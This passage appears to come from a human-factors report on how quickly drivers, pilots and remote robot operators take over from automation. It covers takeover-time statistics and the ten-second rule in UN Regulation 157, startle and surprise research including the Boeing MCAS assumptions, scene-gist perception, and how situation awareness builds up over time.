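Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms of the takeover times, and the 99th percentile is the time by which 99 in 100 drivers have taken over.

Liang and colleagues list a 2016 experiment by Körber and colleagues in which young drivers with no other task took a mean of 3.52 seconds to take over in dense traffic, with a standard deviation of 1.17 seconds. A lognormal distribution with that mean and standard deviation has μ = 1.206 and σ = 0.324, which puts the 99th percentile at about 7.1 seconds. A normal distribution would put it at 6.2 seconds.

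The drivers in this experiment had seven seconds to respond. The average driver touched the controls with half that time left, but if the lognormal distribution is right, about one in a hundred would not have touched them before reaching the obstacle. The experiment could not have recorded those drivers' takeover times, so the published mean and standard deviation may be too low.

The calculation depends on the shape of the distribution, which is least certain in the tail. Zhang and colleagues found that a lognormal distribution fitted their data better than a bell curve, but their data were group averages, and individual drivers may follow a different pattern. They also found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation, so anything that slows the average driver, such as holding a phone, is likely to delay the slowest drivers even more. No formula based on alert volunteers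 can predict how long a sleeping driver will take, and Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to set a safe time budget.

### The ten-second rule

The 2021 text of UN Regulation 157 sets the 10-second limit for automated lane keeping systems. If a handover is foreseeable, for example at a motorway exit, the car must request it early enough to stop before that point. If the driver misses the limit, the car may stop on the motorway.

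The Department for Transport's experiment is a useful test of the 10-second limit. The 97 participants each took over eight times, after two to four minutes of automated driving. During the automated driving, they watched a film on a phone in a cradle, played Tetris on a handheld phone, read a magazine, did a puzzle, drank water, pretended to eat popcorn, or did nothing. The researchers did not mention the limit. They told participants to take over as soon as they felt ready and safe, and gave them up to 30 seconds.

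Average takeover times were between 3 and 5.3 seconds, and most people took over within 10 seconds. The fastest person took 0.70 seconds, during the water task, and the slowest took 24.40 seconds, after reading a magazine. Even with nothing else to do, a few people took as long as 15 seconds. The same people tended to be slow across activities.

The Department for Transport does not report what share of takeovers exceeded 10 seconds during each activity, but the lognormal distribution gives an estimate. The table uses only the London drivers, and its last three columns are calculated from the means and standard deviations.

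| Activity before the request | Mean (standard deviation) | Measured median | Calculated median | 99th percentile | Over 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, in congestion | 3.08 s (2.70) | 2.44 s | 2.3 s | 13.4 s | 2.6% |
| Drinking water | 3.11 s (1.91) | 2.40 s | 2.7 s | 9.9 s | 0.9% |
| Puzzle | 4.43 s (2.19) | 4.04 s | 4.0 s | 11.8 s | 2.4% |
| Magazine | 4.33 s (3.39) | 3.50 s | 3.4 s | 17.0 s | 6.0% |
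| Tetris on a phone | 4.58 s (3.18) | 3.74 s | 3.8 s | 16.2 s | 6.0% |

The calculated medians are within 0.3 seconds of the measured ones, so the lognormal describes the middle of the data quite well. The tail estimates are less reliable because each row is based on about 60 drivers, so one or two very slow people can change the standard deviation a lot. The times for many activities also bunched around two or three values, whereas a lognormal has a single peak. Still, the estimates are good enough to suggest that between 1 and 6 drivers in 100 would miss a 10-second limit.

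That could be too high or too low for real cars. People who know that the car will stop after 10 seconds would probably hurry, as drivers do when they have less time. But the participants knew that a request would come within minutes, and they had practised taking over eight times. The sample also left out people who wear glasses, some of whom would have to change from reading glasses before they could drive. Kuehn and colleagues did build a 10-second limit into their simulator, and the car sometimes had to stop because the driver had not taken over.

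Drivers who took over within the time limit were not always ready to drive. One in six of the London participants, and one in ten at Loughborough, did not reach the speed the situation called for. What they had been doing beforehand does not seem to be the main reason. The London drivers took 18.9 seconds on average to slow down when approaching roadworks if they had had no other activity, and between 14.4 and 19.0 seconds after the various activities.

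Some drivers who took over quickly had not stopped what they were doing. More than 90 per cent of participants put their magazine away completely, but only 12 per cent of the London drivers did the same with the phone game. Sometimes the game kept playing music on the passenger seat, and drivers glanced at it or tried to turn it off while driving. Regulation 157 requires the car to pause whatever is showing on its own screens when it issues a takeover request, but this does not stop a game on the driver's phone.

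## Startle and surprise at the moment of the alarm

Participants in takeover experiments expect a request within minutes, but drivers on ordinary journeys and operators after a quiet afternoon do not. An alarm can startle or surprise them, and the averages for drivers mostly leave out these reactions. Startle is the fast, involuntary bodily reaction to a sudden intense stimulus, such as a loud bang. Surprise is the slower mental reaction to an event that contradicts what a person expected.

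Most research on startle and surprise comes from aviation. French investigators concluded that startle played a major role in the crash of Air France flight 447, which stalled over the Atlantic in 2009. European and American regulators have since encouraged or required airlines to include startle and surprise in pilot training.

### A reflex and a search for an explanation

Landman (2019), in *Managing startle and surprise in the cockpit*, reports that the first measurable reactions begin 10 to 20 milliseconds after a startling stimulus. People blink, their face and neck muscles contract, and they stop what they were doing, then look at what startled them. If it turns out to be harmless, they calm down. If it looks like a threat, the body releases adrenaline and later cortisol, the heart and breathing speed up, and the stress can last as long as the threat does.

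The startle reflex ends before most drivers have touched the steering wheel, but its after-effects may last longer. In the 1960s and 1970s, R. I. Thackray showed that a startling stimulus disrupted pilots' tracking, the skill of holding something steadily on target, for at least 30 seconds. A driver who has just taken over needs much the same skill to stay in lane.

Surprise has no typical duration because it lasts until the person finds an explanation that fits. Startle and surprise can each occur without the other. A pilot in a thunderstorm may jump at a lightning strike without being puzzled by it, whereas a screen that quietly goes blank is puzzling but may not make anyone jump.

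### How surprise holds up a decision

In 2017, Landman and four colleagues published a model of startle and surprise based on a cycle in which a person perceives something, judges what it means, acts, and perceives the result. The judgement depends on a frame, which is knowledge from past experience about how a situation normally develops and what to do in it. Suppose a driver is reading while her car drives itself along an empty motorway, and the car suddenly brakes hard and sounds an alarm. Her frame is for an uneventful trip.

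The driver's first judgement is quick and mostly automatic. A loud noise and a jolt are signs of danger, so she is startled and her stress rises. If the alarm fits her understanding of the situation, for example because she knew that the motorway was about to end, she can act straight away.

Hard braking on an empty road does not fit the driver's frame, so she has to make a slower judgement about it. In the model, she is surprised only if the mismatch is large enough, since people easily miss faint signs of something they think unlikely. She can then make sense of the braking in three ways. She can decide that she was mistaken and the car hardly braked. She can keep her frame and add to it, for example by noticing a stopped car ahead. Or she can replace the frame with another, such as that a sensor has failed and the car is braking for no reason.

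Landman and her colleagues use the term "reframing" for replacing a frame, or understanding of the situation, that doesn't fit. Until the driver has a frame that fits, she does not know what to look for and tends to react to one thing after another instead of planning.

People avoid reframing when they can. The trusting drivers on the Swedish test track, many of whom went on expecting the car to act, may be an example. Reframing is even harder under stress, because attention shifts from goals to whatever is most conspicuous or threatening, working memory holds less, and people prefer familiar, simple solutions. Landman suggests that this happened to the Air France crew. Their training had covered the dangers of flying too fast much better than stalls at high altitude, so they may have mistaken the signs of a stall for excessive speed.

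An explanation that someone has just used also comes to mind easily. In 2013, the crew of a Boeing 737 near Brisbane corrected an unwanted climb that the autopilot had caused. When the aircraft later began to roll, they blamed the autopilot again and took 80 seconds to realise that it was off.

The model does not predict how long any of this takes, and its account of the accidents is an interpretation made afterward. Landman tested one part of it in an experiment with non-pilots. She misled them about which way an aircraft was tilting, then asked them to level the wings using the artificial horizon, the instrument that shows the tilt. Some misread the instrument and rolled the wrong way, too quickly for startle or stress to be a likely cause. This suggests that a wrong frame can cause errors by itself.

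### Experiments with pilots

Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, put 20 pilots through the same stall twice in a moving simulator. In a stall, the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle, and the pilot must push the nose down. All 20 had practised recoveries shortly before. In one run, they knew the stall would come as they passed a landmark. In the other, they believed a new part of the experiment, about spatial disorientation, had begun, and the researchers asked them to rate their motion sickness on a scale beside the throttle just as the stall started.

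| Outcome | Stall expected | Stall unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Mean time to first response | 2.02 s | 4.12 s |
| Pushed the nose down before strong inputs to other controls | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Switched off the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Pushed down promptly and firmly enough | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the trim control to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Fourteen pilots followed fewer steps when the stall was unexpected, and none followed more, though all of them recovered safely. The two-second delay partly reflects the time they needed to look back from the rating scale to the instruments, so the experiment cannot show how much of the delay surprise caused. A driver who has been looking at a phone also has to look back at the road.

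The pilots rated their surprise at 1.4 out of 10 for the expected stall and 8.4 for the unexpected one. Startle ratings rose less, from 1.2 to 4.3. Anxiety did not differ significantly, and heart rate rose by about 14 beats a minute both times. Skin conductance, another sign of arousal, rose more when the stall was unexpected, so stress may have played some part.

*The Effects of Startle on Pilots During Critical Events*, by Martin, Murray and Bates, describes a June 2012 experiment in which 18 pilots each flew two instrument approaches in an airline simulator. Landman adds that they had to break off the approach and climb away, once in normal conditions and once after a fire alarm and the sound of an explosion. The noise was meant to startle the pilots and did not change what they had to do, but a third of them began the climb late after hearing it.

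Real crews may delay longer. Martin and colleagues describe an accident in which the automatic throttle cut the engines to idle. The captain took over but left them at idle for nine seconds, and the aircraft stalled. The researchers think startle may have contributed.

Pilots rehearse many emergencies, but they usually know which one is coming. *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), by NASA psychologist Steve Casner and airline pilots Richard Geven and Kent Williams, compared pilots' responses to emergencies they expected and to the same emergencies unannounced. Landman and colleagues cite it as evidence that pilots respond later to an event they do not expect. Pilots in the study also had more difficulty recognising unannounced wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, and responding to it correctly.

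In a 2014 experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, 78 per cent of pilots made errors when recovering from an unexpected stall, although they had carried out the procedure many times. The experiment did not include an expected stall for comparison, so surprise may not have caused all of the errors.

Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026), in *Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, found an effect of startle, but not of surprise, on pilots' information processing. Twenty-six pilots each flew eight short flights in a simulator, most of them with an event such as an engine failure, a lightning strike or a blank display. While flying, they heard a series of numbers and pressed a button once for odd numbers and twice for even ones. Slower answers meant they had less attention to spare. After each flight, the pilots rated their startle and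 surprise from 1 to 5.

Each extra point on the startle rating slowed answers by 49 milliseconds, so answers would be about 0.2 seconds slower at the highest rating than at the lowest. Surprise had no significant effect. An engine failure slowed answers by 0.26 seconds compared with a normal take-off, even after adjusting for startle and surprise.

The slowing was worst on the first number after an event. It faded quickly after the lightning strike and the blank display, but lasted for the whole 28-second test when pilots had to correct the aircraft's motion or when a false stall alarm kept sounding. An alarm that continues after a driver has taken over might likewise take attention away from the road.

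These results do not contradict the stall experiment, because the number task measures spare attention and the stall experiment measured whether pilots carried out the right procedure. Chen and colleagues also suspect that their surprising events were too easy to explain.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Designers who rely on a person to correct a fault have to assume how quickly that person will act. The Boeing 737 MAX had software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wings were close to a stall. Shepardson (2019) reports that Boeing, in its safety assessments, assumed "immediate and appropriate pilot corrective actions" if such a system moved the controls by mistake. Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed after MCAS activated wrongly, one flown by Lion Air in October 2018 and the other by Ethiopian Airlines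 in March 2019.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, took part in both investigations. Its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) examines how the crews' responses differed from what Boeing had assumed. Several alerts and indications appeared at once, and Aerospace America quotes the agency's finding that the combination did not prompt the pilots to perform the correct procedure immediately. The NTSB stressed that it was criticising the assumptions, not the pilots.

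The model of startle and surprise helps to explain why the assumption was too optimistic. The crew could read each alert as a sign of a different problem, and they had to find the one that explained them all while the aircraft was pushing its nose down. Even in the stall experiment, where pilots faced one familiar problem they had just practised, they took about four seconds on average to respond to an unexpected stall.

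Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the United States, let manufacturers make such assumptions about pilots but did not clearly explain how to account for several simultaneous alerts. The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA, most of which are listed in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019). Among other things, it recommended that the FAA develop better methods for testing assumptions about pilots, write those methods into its rules, and have manufacturers reassess most other airliners.

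By September 2019, the FAA's deputy administrator, Dan Elwell, had described limits on the redesigned MCAS. It would not operate if the aircraft's two sensor readings differed by 5.5 degrees or more, and it could operate only once before the crew had completely resolved the problem. These limits make it less likely that an aircraft's safety depends on an immediate response from the pilots.

### Breathing, checklists and unpredictable practice

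Startling people repeatedly is unlikely to prepare them for an alarm, because the startle reflex weakens when the same stimulus is repeated within a short time but returns after a break. Researchers have therefore concentrated on helping people manage stress and form a new understanding of the situation. Landman's thesis reports the best-documented trials of this approach.

In one trial, 20 airline pilots practised engine and rudder failures in a simulated light aircraft. Ten met the failures in mixed order, under changing conditions and with little information beforehand. The other ten repeated each failure several times and always knew what was coming. All 20 then flew a circuit in which one engine gradually lost power and the rudder later lost most of its effect. The pilots whose practice had been unpredictable were more likely to apply what they had learned, and more of them landed successfully.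 The groups were small and the test drew on the same skills as the practice, so the trial is weak evidence of whether such practice would help in other kinds of emergency.

A checklist might help pilots manage startle and surprise. Landman trained 12 pilots to relax for a moment, call out the aircraft's basic flight data, outline the problem and then make a plan. Another 12 had similar training without the checklist. In four startling test flights, the checklist group planned ahead better and made decisions earlier, but their immediate responses were worse. They tended to start the checklist too soon, when they should have been controlling the aircraft.

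An airline's own method was simpler but no more successful. Its pilots learned to turn their heads slowly from the side window, across the instruments, to the other pilot, to give themselves time and an overview. Very few did this in the simulator flight that followed, and the pilots had a low opinion of the method. Instructors had explained and practised the checklist more thoroughly, so the results don't show that the head turn is a worse method.

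Changes to stall training have also had limited results. *Negative transfer of training*, a simulator study, compared ways of teaching pilots to recover after the stall alarm has sounded. One method seemed to help them recognise stalls, but there were few significant differences in performance.

### What carries over to remote operators

No studies from 2025 or 2026 appear to have measured startle or surprise in remote operators, or in drivers during a takeover, though some may exist. The following is therefore inferred from research on pilots.

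Startle is probably a smaller problem for a remote operator than for a driver. She is in no bodily danger, so her stress should fade soon after the alarm unless she sees that someone near the vehicle is at risk. She also usually has time to recover. *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes a sequence, based on expert interviews, in which the vehicle reaches a safe state before the operator takes control.

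Surprise does not depend on bodily danger. The pilots in the simulators made more mistakes when a stall was unexpected, even though they were physically safe. In this respect, their results may apply better to remote operators, who are also physically safe, than to pilots in the air.

A long quiet period before the alarm could make surprise worse. Landman and her colleagues expect people to have more trouble working out an explanation when they are mentally unprepared, for example after a long stretch of automated flight. *When Context Dominates* (2026), a study of drivers, similarly describes prolonged passive monitoring as a cause of late hazard recognition.

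An operator who has just handled several similar requests may be better prepared to act but more likely to use the wrong frame. If the last five robots stopped for parked vans, she may assume the sixth did too, just as the crew near Brisbane blamed the autopilot a second time.

A short checklist may suit her better than it suits a driver or a pilot. If the robot has stopped safely, taking a few seconds to look over the scene and state the problem does little harm, and it could help her plan better, as it did for the checklist group. But if a robot is still moving towards someone, she should stop it first.

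## What a person grasps in the first glance at a scene

When an operator connects to a delivery robot, she sees almost at once that it is standing on a city street, without having to pick out the kerb, the shopfronts and the parked cars one by one. Psychologists call this scene gist, the general meaning and layout that a viewer grasps in a single glance. People move their eyes three or four times a second, so a glance lasts about a quarter to a third of a second.

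### Flashes and masks

To measure gist, researchers flash a photograph the viewer has never seen, often for less than a tenth of a second. They then show a mask, another image in the same place, such as a jumble of lines. Without a mask, a trace of the photograph can persist in the visual system for 200 to 300 milliseconds (ms), and the viewer can go on interpreting it. After the mask, the viewer answers a question about the photograph. The researchers shorten the exposure until the answers are no better than guesses.

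Understanding a briefly flashed picture takes longer than the exposure itself. In *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, Thorpe, Fize and Marlot (1996) flashed photographs for 20 ms and asked viewers whether each one contained an animal. Electrodes on the scalp picked up a difference between the two kinds of photograph about 150 ms after the picture appeared. Practice does not seem to shorten this. In *A limit to the speed of processing in ultra-rapid visual categorization*, Fabre-Thorpe, Delorme and colleagues (2001) trained people on a set of photographs for three weeks, and they categorised new photographs just as fast as the familiar ones.

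Responding takes longer still. In experiments where people spot animals in pictures, the fastest reliable responses come a little under 300 ms after the picture appears. People need about 900 ms to name a pictured object aloud, partly because they have to find the word. That is still only about a third of the 2.72 seconds that drivers take on average to resume control of a car.

Viewers can also understand a picture without keeping it in memory. In Potter's *Meaning in visual search* (1975), people looked for a particular picture in a sequence shown at up to eight a second. Those who knew only its name, such as "a boat", found it as accurately as those who had seen it beforehand, so they must have understood the pictures as they went by. When Potter later tested memory for pictures shown at similar speeds, people recognised far fewer than they could detect. Storing a picture seems to take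 a few hundred milliseconds more than understanding it. An operator who flicks through six camera views in two seconds may therefore understand each one but remember few of them.

### The 13-millisecond claim

Potter, Wyble and colleagues (2013), in *Detecting meaning in RSVP at 13 ms per picture*, argued that people can detect what a picture is about after seeing it for 13 ms. In rapid serial visual presentation (RSVP), pictures follow one another in the same place, and each masks the one before. The 32 participants saw sequences of six photographs and said whether one matched a short description, such as "bear catching fish". Half read the description before the sequence and half afterwards. Both groups did better than chance even at 13 ms per picture.

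Many researchers believe that people become aware of a picture only after signals travel up to the brain's higher visual areas and back down. Potter and colleagues estimate that the round trip takes at least 50 ms. If seeing a picture for 13 ms is enough, awareness may need only a single pass upwards.

Other researchers repeated the experiment and got the same result with photographs as masks. When they used dense patterns of coloured lines instead, viewers did no better than chance at 13 or 27 ms but still succeeded at 53 ms. This is probably because many photographs contain plain areas, such as sky, that leave part of the previous picture unmasked. If so, viewers in the original experiment had more than 13 ms to process each picture. A follow-up with line masks and finer time steps found that viewers needed just over 30 ms to recognise a scene, about as long as they needed to recognise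 the colour or tilt of a single line. The 13 ms figure is therefore probably too low, but a single upward pass may still be enough.

For someone taking over a robot, 20 ms either way makes no practical difference. Another result from Potter and colleagues matters more. People who said they had seen a described picture then had to pick it out from two pictures that both fitted the description. They chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Often they knew they had seen flowers but not which ones.

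### What viewers notice first

In *What do we perceive in a glance of a real-world scene?* (Fei-Fei, Iyer and colleagues, 2007), 22 people each viewed 90 greyscale photographs of everyday places and typed what they had seen in their own words. Each photograph was shown for 27 to 500 ms, followed by a mask. Five other people checked the descriptions against a list of 105 features. The table shows roughly when each kind of information became common or reliable.

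| Exposure | What viewers reported |
|---|---|
| 27–40 ms | Light and dark areas, simple shapes, sometimes something alive |
| 53 ms | That the scene was outdoors |
| 67–80 ms | That the scene was indoors, the type of place, and many objects |
| 107 ms | People, buildings, offices, city streets, sport and social interaction |
| 500 ms | Dogs, cats and birds, shops, and structures such as roads and bridges |

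The times are averages. Viewers described a simple photograph almost as well after 107 ms as after 500 ms, but the longer exposure helped a great deal with a cluttered one. At the shorter exposures, viewers also mistook indoor scenes for outdoor ones much more often than the reverse. Viewers probably saw more than they typed, so the figures are more likely to underestimate how much of the gist they grasped than to overestimate it.

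In *The Briefest of Glances* (2009), Michelle Greene and Aude Oliva asked viewers more specific questions, some about a place's general properties, such as whether it was large or could be moved through, and others about its type, such as whether it was a mountain or a lake. Viewers needed to see a scene for 19 to 67 ms, depending on the question, to be right 75 per cent of the time, and they stopped improving at about 100 ms. The general properties needed less time than the types, so a viewer may be able to tell that she could walk through a place before she can tell what it is. *The Time Course of Natural Scene Processing Revisited*, a conference abstract, argues that this does not prove that the brain works out the general properties sooner or with less effort.

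### Recognising a place from its layout

Oliva and Antonio Torralba proposed in 2001 that people can recognise a scene from its overall layout and texture, without first recognising objects in it, such as the cooker and sink in a kitchen. *Spatiotemporal cortical dynamics for visual scene processing as revealed by EEG decoding* lists the five properties in their theory, the spatial envelope model. Naturalness separates the straight edges of built places from the irregular outlines of natural ones. Openness is high on a beach with a visible horizon and low in a forest. Roughness rises with the amount of fine detail, expansion with how strongly lines converge into the distance, as along a street, and ruggedness with how far the ground departs from level.

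The model estimates these properties without identifying any object. It first measures how much of the picture's pattern lies at each scale and in each direction. A row of tall buildings, for example, produces many strong vertical edges. Each property is then a weighted sum:

property = Σ (weight × strength of the pattern)

The sum runs over all scales and directions. Each property has its own weights, which Oliva and Torralba fitted to photographs that people had ordered by that property. Pictures with similar property values usually show the same type of place, so the model classifies a new picture by the known pictures whose values are closest. On this account, a person who has seen thousands of streets recognises a new one because its layout resembles those of the streets they have seen.

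In one well-known example of how strong the effect can be, viewers of a blurred photograph confidently describe a street lined with buildings, but the sharp version shows that the buildings are pieces of furniture. The layout resembled a street, so viewers interpreted everything in it accordingly.

People probably rely on more than layout to grasp a scene at first glance. *Opinion on the event-related potential signature of automatic detection of violated regularity* describes an experiment by Hagmann and Potter in which viewers could identify colour, greyscale and moderately blurred pictures at 80 ms, but could not reliably identify pictures reduced to their coarsest patterns. In the free descriptions, objects and types of place began to appear at similar exposures, which does not suggest that people always recognise the place first.

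### Hazards on the road

A driver has to detect hazards and decide how to avoid them, as well as recognize what kind of road she is on. Benjamin Wolfe and colleagues showed drivers very short clips of road video. The drivers needed only a fraction of a second of video to detect a hazard, but they needed more to choose which way to steer around it. Older drivers needed more video than younger ones for both tasks. The participants were waiting for each clip and knew what to look for, so a driver who looks up from a book would probably do worse.

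Poorer eyesight may explain much of why people respond to hazards more slowly as they age. Horswill and colleagues (2009) gave a video test of hazard perception to 118 Australian drivers aged 65 or over, and the older drivers in the group responded more slowly. Two measures of vision largely accounted for this: how well drivers could see faint differences between light and dark, and how much of the view they could take in at a glance. An older operator with good eyesight may therefore be little slower than a younger one, but a dim or washed-out video feed could be harder for operators whose eyesight has declined.

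Drivers who see a hazard quickly may still respond slowly. According to *Effects of hazard types on drivers' risk rating and hazard response*, several experiments have found that young novices see hazards about as soon as experienced drivers but then take longer to respond. Response time also depends on how dangerous the driver judges the hazard to be. These results fit the crashes on the Swedish test track, where drivers looked straight at the object but expected the car to deal with it.

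### What a glance leaves out

Gist does not include the number of things in a scene. In the follow-up to the 13 ms experiment, viewers saw five, six or seven lines and had to say whether there were exactly six. They could not do this even at 82 ms, the longest exposure, though they could recognise whole scenes in less than half that time. An operator who glances at a crossing may know that people are waiting without knowing whether there are four or seven.

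People also do not reliably identify small or individual objects at a glance. *To Grasp the World at a Glance*, a review of research on attention, reports that people who see a scene for 20 to 100 ms usually grasp its theme but miss many details and often cannot identify particular objects. In free descriptions of photographs shown for 40 to 107 ms, viewers were better at reporting buildings in the photographs whose setting they recognised best (average correlation 0.31), but there was little or no such relationship for vehicles (0.01) or people (−0.08). An operator may therefore correctly recognise a street but miss a cyclist on it.

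A glance provides little information about movement, because a still picture contains no speeds and a quarter of a second of video contains very little change. Viewers get a rough idea of where things are, but they need to watch a traffic scene for one to 20 seconds to rebuild it from memory with each car in its place.

Viewers can sometimes tell what people are doing to each other. In an experiment described in *Seeing for speaking*, they saw drawings in which, for example, a hunter either aimed at a buffalo or faced away from it. After 100 ms, they judged correctly in 80 per cent of cases whether the scene made sense. But intentions often become clear only from what happens next. The woman with the pushchair looks much the same whether she is about to wait for the robot or squeeze past it.

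A glance also cannot show what happened before it. If a van pulled up beside the robot a minute ago, the operator sees a parked van and cannot know that its driver is about to get out.

People tend not to notice these gaps. In change blindness experiments, researchers alternate two versions of a photograph with a brief blank screen between them. One version might lack an aircraft's engine or have a wall in a different place. People spot the change immediately when there is no blank, but with the blank they can search for many seconds without finding it, even when it covers a large part of the picture. Fei-Fei and colleagues, citing 1997 experiments by Rensink, O'Regan and Clark, suggest that viewers miss changes that have little to do with the scene's overall meaning. When other researchers described such changes, many more people predicted they would notice them than actually did.

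The same overconfidence could affect an operator whose video freezes briefly or who looks away to read a message. When the video resumes or she looks back, she sees the same street and may feel that she has kept track of it, even if a child has stepped off the kerb. So an operator's statement that she has seen enough is weak evidence that she has.

### Unfamiliar camera views

Gist experiments mostly use ordinary photographs, and Fei-Fei and colleagues chose theirs largely from snapshots on personal websites. People take such pictures from roughly their own eye level, with lenses that keep straight lines straight. A robot's camera may sit at knee height or look down from an arm, often through a wide-angle lens, so we can only infer how well people grasp the gist of a scene from those views.

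If the spatial envelope model is right, each of these changes alters the properties that viewers rely on. From knee height, a kerb or a table can fill much of the view and make an open place look enclosed. A wide-angle lens bends straight edges and makes distant things look smaller and further away, so a short corridor may look long. The operator will probably still get a gist, but it will be the gist of the familiar place that the picture most resembles, as with the furniture that looked like a street.

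Viewers needed longer exposures for cluttered photographs, and *Attention in natural scenes* also reports that rapid recognition gets worse when there are several objects in the foreground. In a storeroom full of half-open boxes, knowing the layout gives the operator little help in judging what the robot's arm might hit, so she has to examine the objects one at a time.

A wrong gist also leads the operator to look in the wrong places. *Web pages*, a study of what people see of a website in a single glance, notes that gist speeds up the search for a person in a scene by indicating where people are likely to be. An operator who mistakes a loading bay for a car park may look for pedestrians between the vehicles and miss the worker on the raised platform. Like the pilots who began with the wrong frame, she then has to notice that something does not fit before she starts looking elsewhere.

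A few words of text may help to prevent this. In Potter and colleagues' experiment, people who read the description before the pictures did considerably better at 80 ms than people who read it afterwards, but no better at 13 ms. An operator has much longer than 80 ms, so a request that names the place and the camera's height should give her a better starting point than the picture alone.

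## From the first glance to a working picture of a moving scene

With one glance, the operator at the fence can see that she is on a pavement beside a street, but she has to keep looking to see where the woman with the pushchair is heading. People see sharply only in a small area around the point they are looking at, so they have to look at the parts of a scene one after another. At three or four looks a second, a driver with six cars around her needs about two seconds to look at each car once. In practice she needs longer, because some looks go to the road itself or return to a car she has already seen.

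In search tasks, people start with short looks and large jumps across the picture, then settle into longer looks at things close together. Pylyshyn and Storm found in 1988 that people can track up to five moving objects at once. A driver with more cars than that to follow has to rely on where she last saw some of them, and they will have moved since.

Speed takes longer to judge than position because the driver has to see the gap change. Suppose a car is 50 metres ahead and travelling 1.25 metres a second (4.5 km/h) slower than the driver's own. After one second the gap has shrunk by 2.5 per cent, which is hard to see, and after ten seconds by 25 per cent. Braking is even harder to judge, because people cannot see a change of speed directly and have to compare at least two judgements of speed. To tell what another driver intends, a driver has to watch long enough to see the car drift or slow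 down.

### Rebuilding the traffic from memory

Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, measured how this picture builds up. In their study, 34 licensed drivers aged 20 to 31 watched 24 animated videos of a three-lane motorway, seen from a car travelling at about 100 km/h in the middle lane. The videos lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds and contained four or six other cars, some visible only in the mirrors. After each video, participants placed cars on an overhead plan of the road and marked each as slower than, faster than or as fast as their own car.

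The researchers divided the participants into two groups that saw the same traffic up to the same final moment, but one group's video started earlier. Differences in accuracy between the groups are therefore more likely to come from viewing time than from the difficulty of the scene.

The error values appear in Coster (2015), *A Method for Determining How Much Time People Need to Understand Traffic Situations*, a master's thesis on the same experiment. Coster counted a car as found if the participant placed one within 38 metres of it along the road, and scored each missed car as an error of 38 metres.

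| Outcome | Four cars, after 1 s and 20 s | Six cars, after 1 s and 20 s |
|---|---|---|
| Error in the number of cars | 14% and 1% | 19% and 6% |
| Cars found | 80% and 90% | 76% and 90% |
| Average distance error, including missed cars | 21.2 m and 15.9 m | 19.9 m and 14.4 m |

People shown six cars for one second got the number wrong by about one. With more time, the distance error fell mainly because they missed fewer cars. For the cars they found, the error did not shrink significantly after three seconds, and it was no larger with six cars than with four. People who have too little time seem to miss some cars entirely rather than remember all of them vaguely.

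Lu and colleagues found that participants stopped improving at different times for different parts of the task. Their ability to choose the right lane did not improve after 3 seconds. Their accuracy did not improve significantly after 7 seconds for the number of cars, or after 12 seconds for the cars' positions. Their speed judgements were still improving between 12 and 20 seconds, so Lu and colleagues concluded that people need 20 seconds or more to judge relative speeds.

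The 7-second figure is slightly optimistic, because participants counted better after 20 seconds than after 7, although the improvement fell just short of the researchers' strict threshold for statistical significance. The 20-second figure may be too high for many real situations, because no car was more than 9 km/h faster or slower than the participant's own. A driver would probably notice a car closing at 40 km/h much sooner.

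Participants' eyes followed the same order. Between two and four seconds into a video, they divided their attention about equally between the road ahead and the three mirrors. From about seven seconds on, they looked mostly at the road. Lu and colleagues interpret this as people first working out where the cars are and then following individual ones. The eye tracker produced usable data for only 21 of the 34 participants, and only the longest videos show what people did after 12 seconds.

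People are poor judges of whether they have looked for long enough. In a pilot study, seven people watched similar videos and pressed a key when they felt ready to take over safely. None pressed it in less than three seconds, and 12 seconds was generally enough. But in the main experiment, participants who said they had too little time placed the cars no less accurately than the others.

Drivers spend about the first half-second after a takeover request looking up from what they were doing. If the motorway videos are a fair guide, the average driver makes the first input about two seconds later, knowing roughly which lanes are occupied but not reliably how many cars there are or how fast they are going.

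### Choosing before the picture is complete

Drivers may not need a complete picture of the scene to act sensibly. Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020), in *Take over! A video-clip study measuring attention, situation awareness, and decision-making*, tested this by adding a hazard. They analysed the answers of 32 students, aged 22 to 29, who watched videos of the same kind of motorway, usually with five other cars. Some videos had no hazard, while in others, which lasted one to nine seconds, the car ahead braked to a standstill. By the end it was about 20 metres away, too close for the participant's car to stop in time.

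After each video, participants had five seconds to choose between steering left, steering right, braking and doing nothing. In some hazard videos, cars blocked one or both of the neighbouring lanes. When both were blocked, braking was the correct answer because it would at least soften the collision. Participants rebuilt the scene as seen from above only after choosing.

With three to nine seconds of video, participants chose correctly about 95 per cent of the time when there was no hazard and 75 to 80 per cent of the time when there was one. Watching for longer did not significantly improve their choices in the hazard videos. The researchers think this is because participants could tell which lanes were blocked only at the end of each video.

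Participants gave 498 answers to the hazard videos, and 110 were wrong. Most of the wrong answers were cautious. In 76, participants chose to brake although a lane was free, and in 18 they chose to do nothing. Only 16 would have taken them into a blocked lane.

Many people steered the correct way but later left out the nearby car that made it correct. When the left lane was blocked and the right lane was free, participants steered right 90 times, but in 31 per cent of those cases they later placed no car close by on the left. In the mirror-image videos, they steered left 99 times and omitted the nearby car on the right in 48 per cent of those cases. People who chose well were no better than others at remembering the number or positions of the cars, though they tended to judge speeds more accurately.

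Luck and habit cannot explain much of the result, although Lu, Happee and de Winter suggest that some participants may have acted from habit, such as always overtaking on the left. In the videos with one blocked lane, participants steered into the free lane 189 times and into the blocked one only 4 times. They must have known which lane was blocked when they chose, even if they could not place the car accurately a few seconds later. A person can therefore know enough for one decision well before they can describe the scene.

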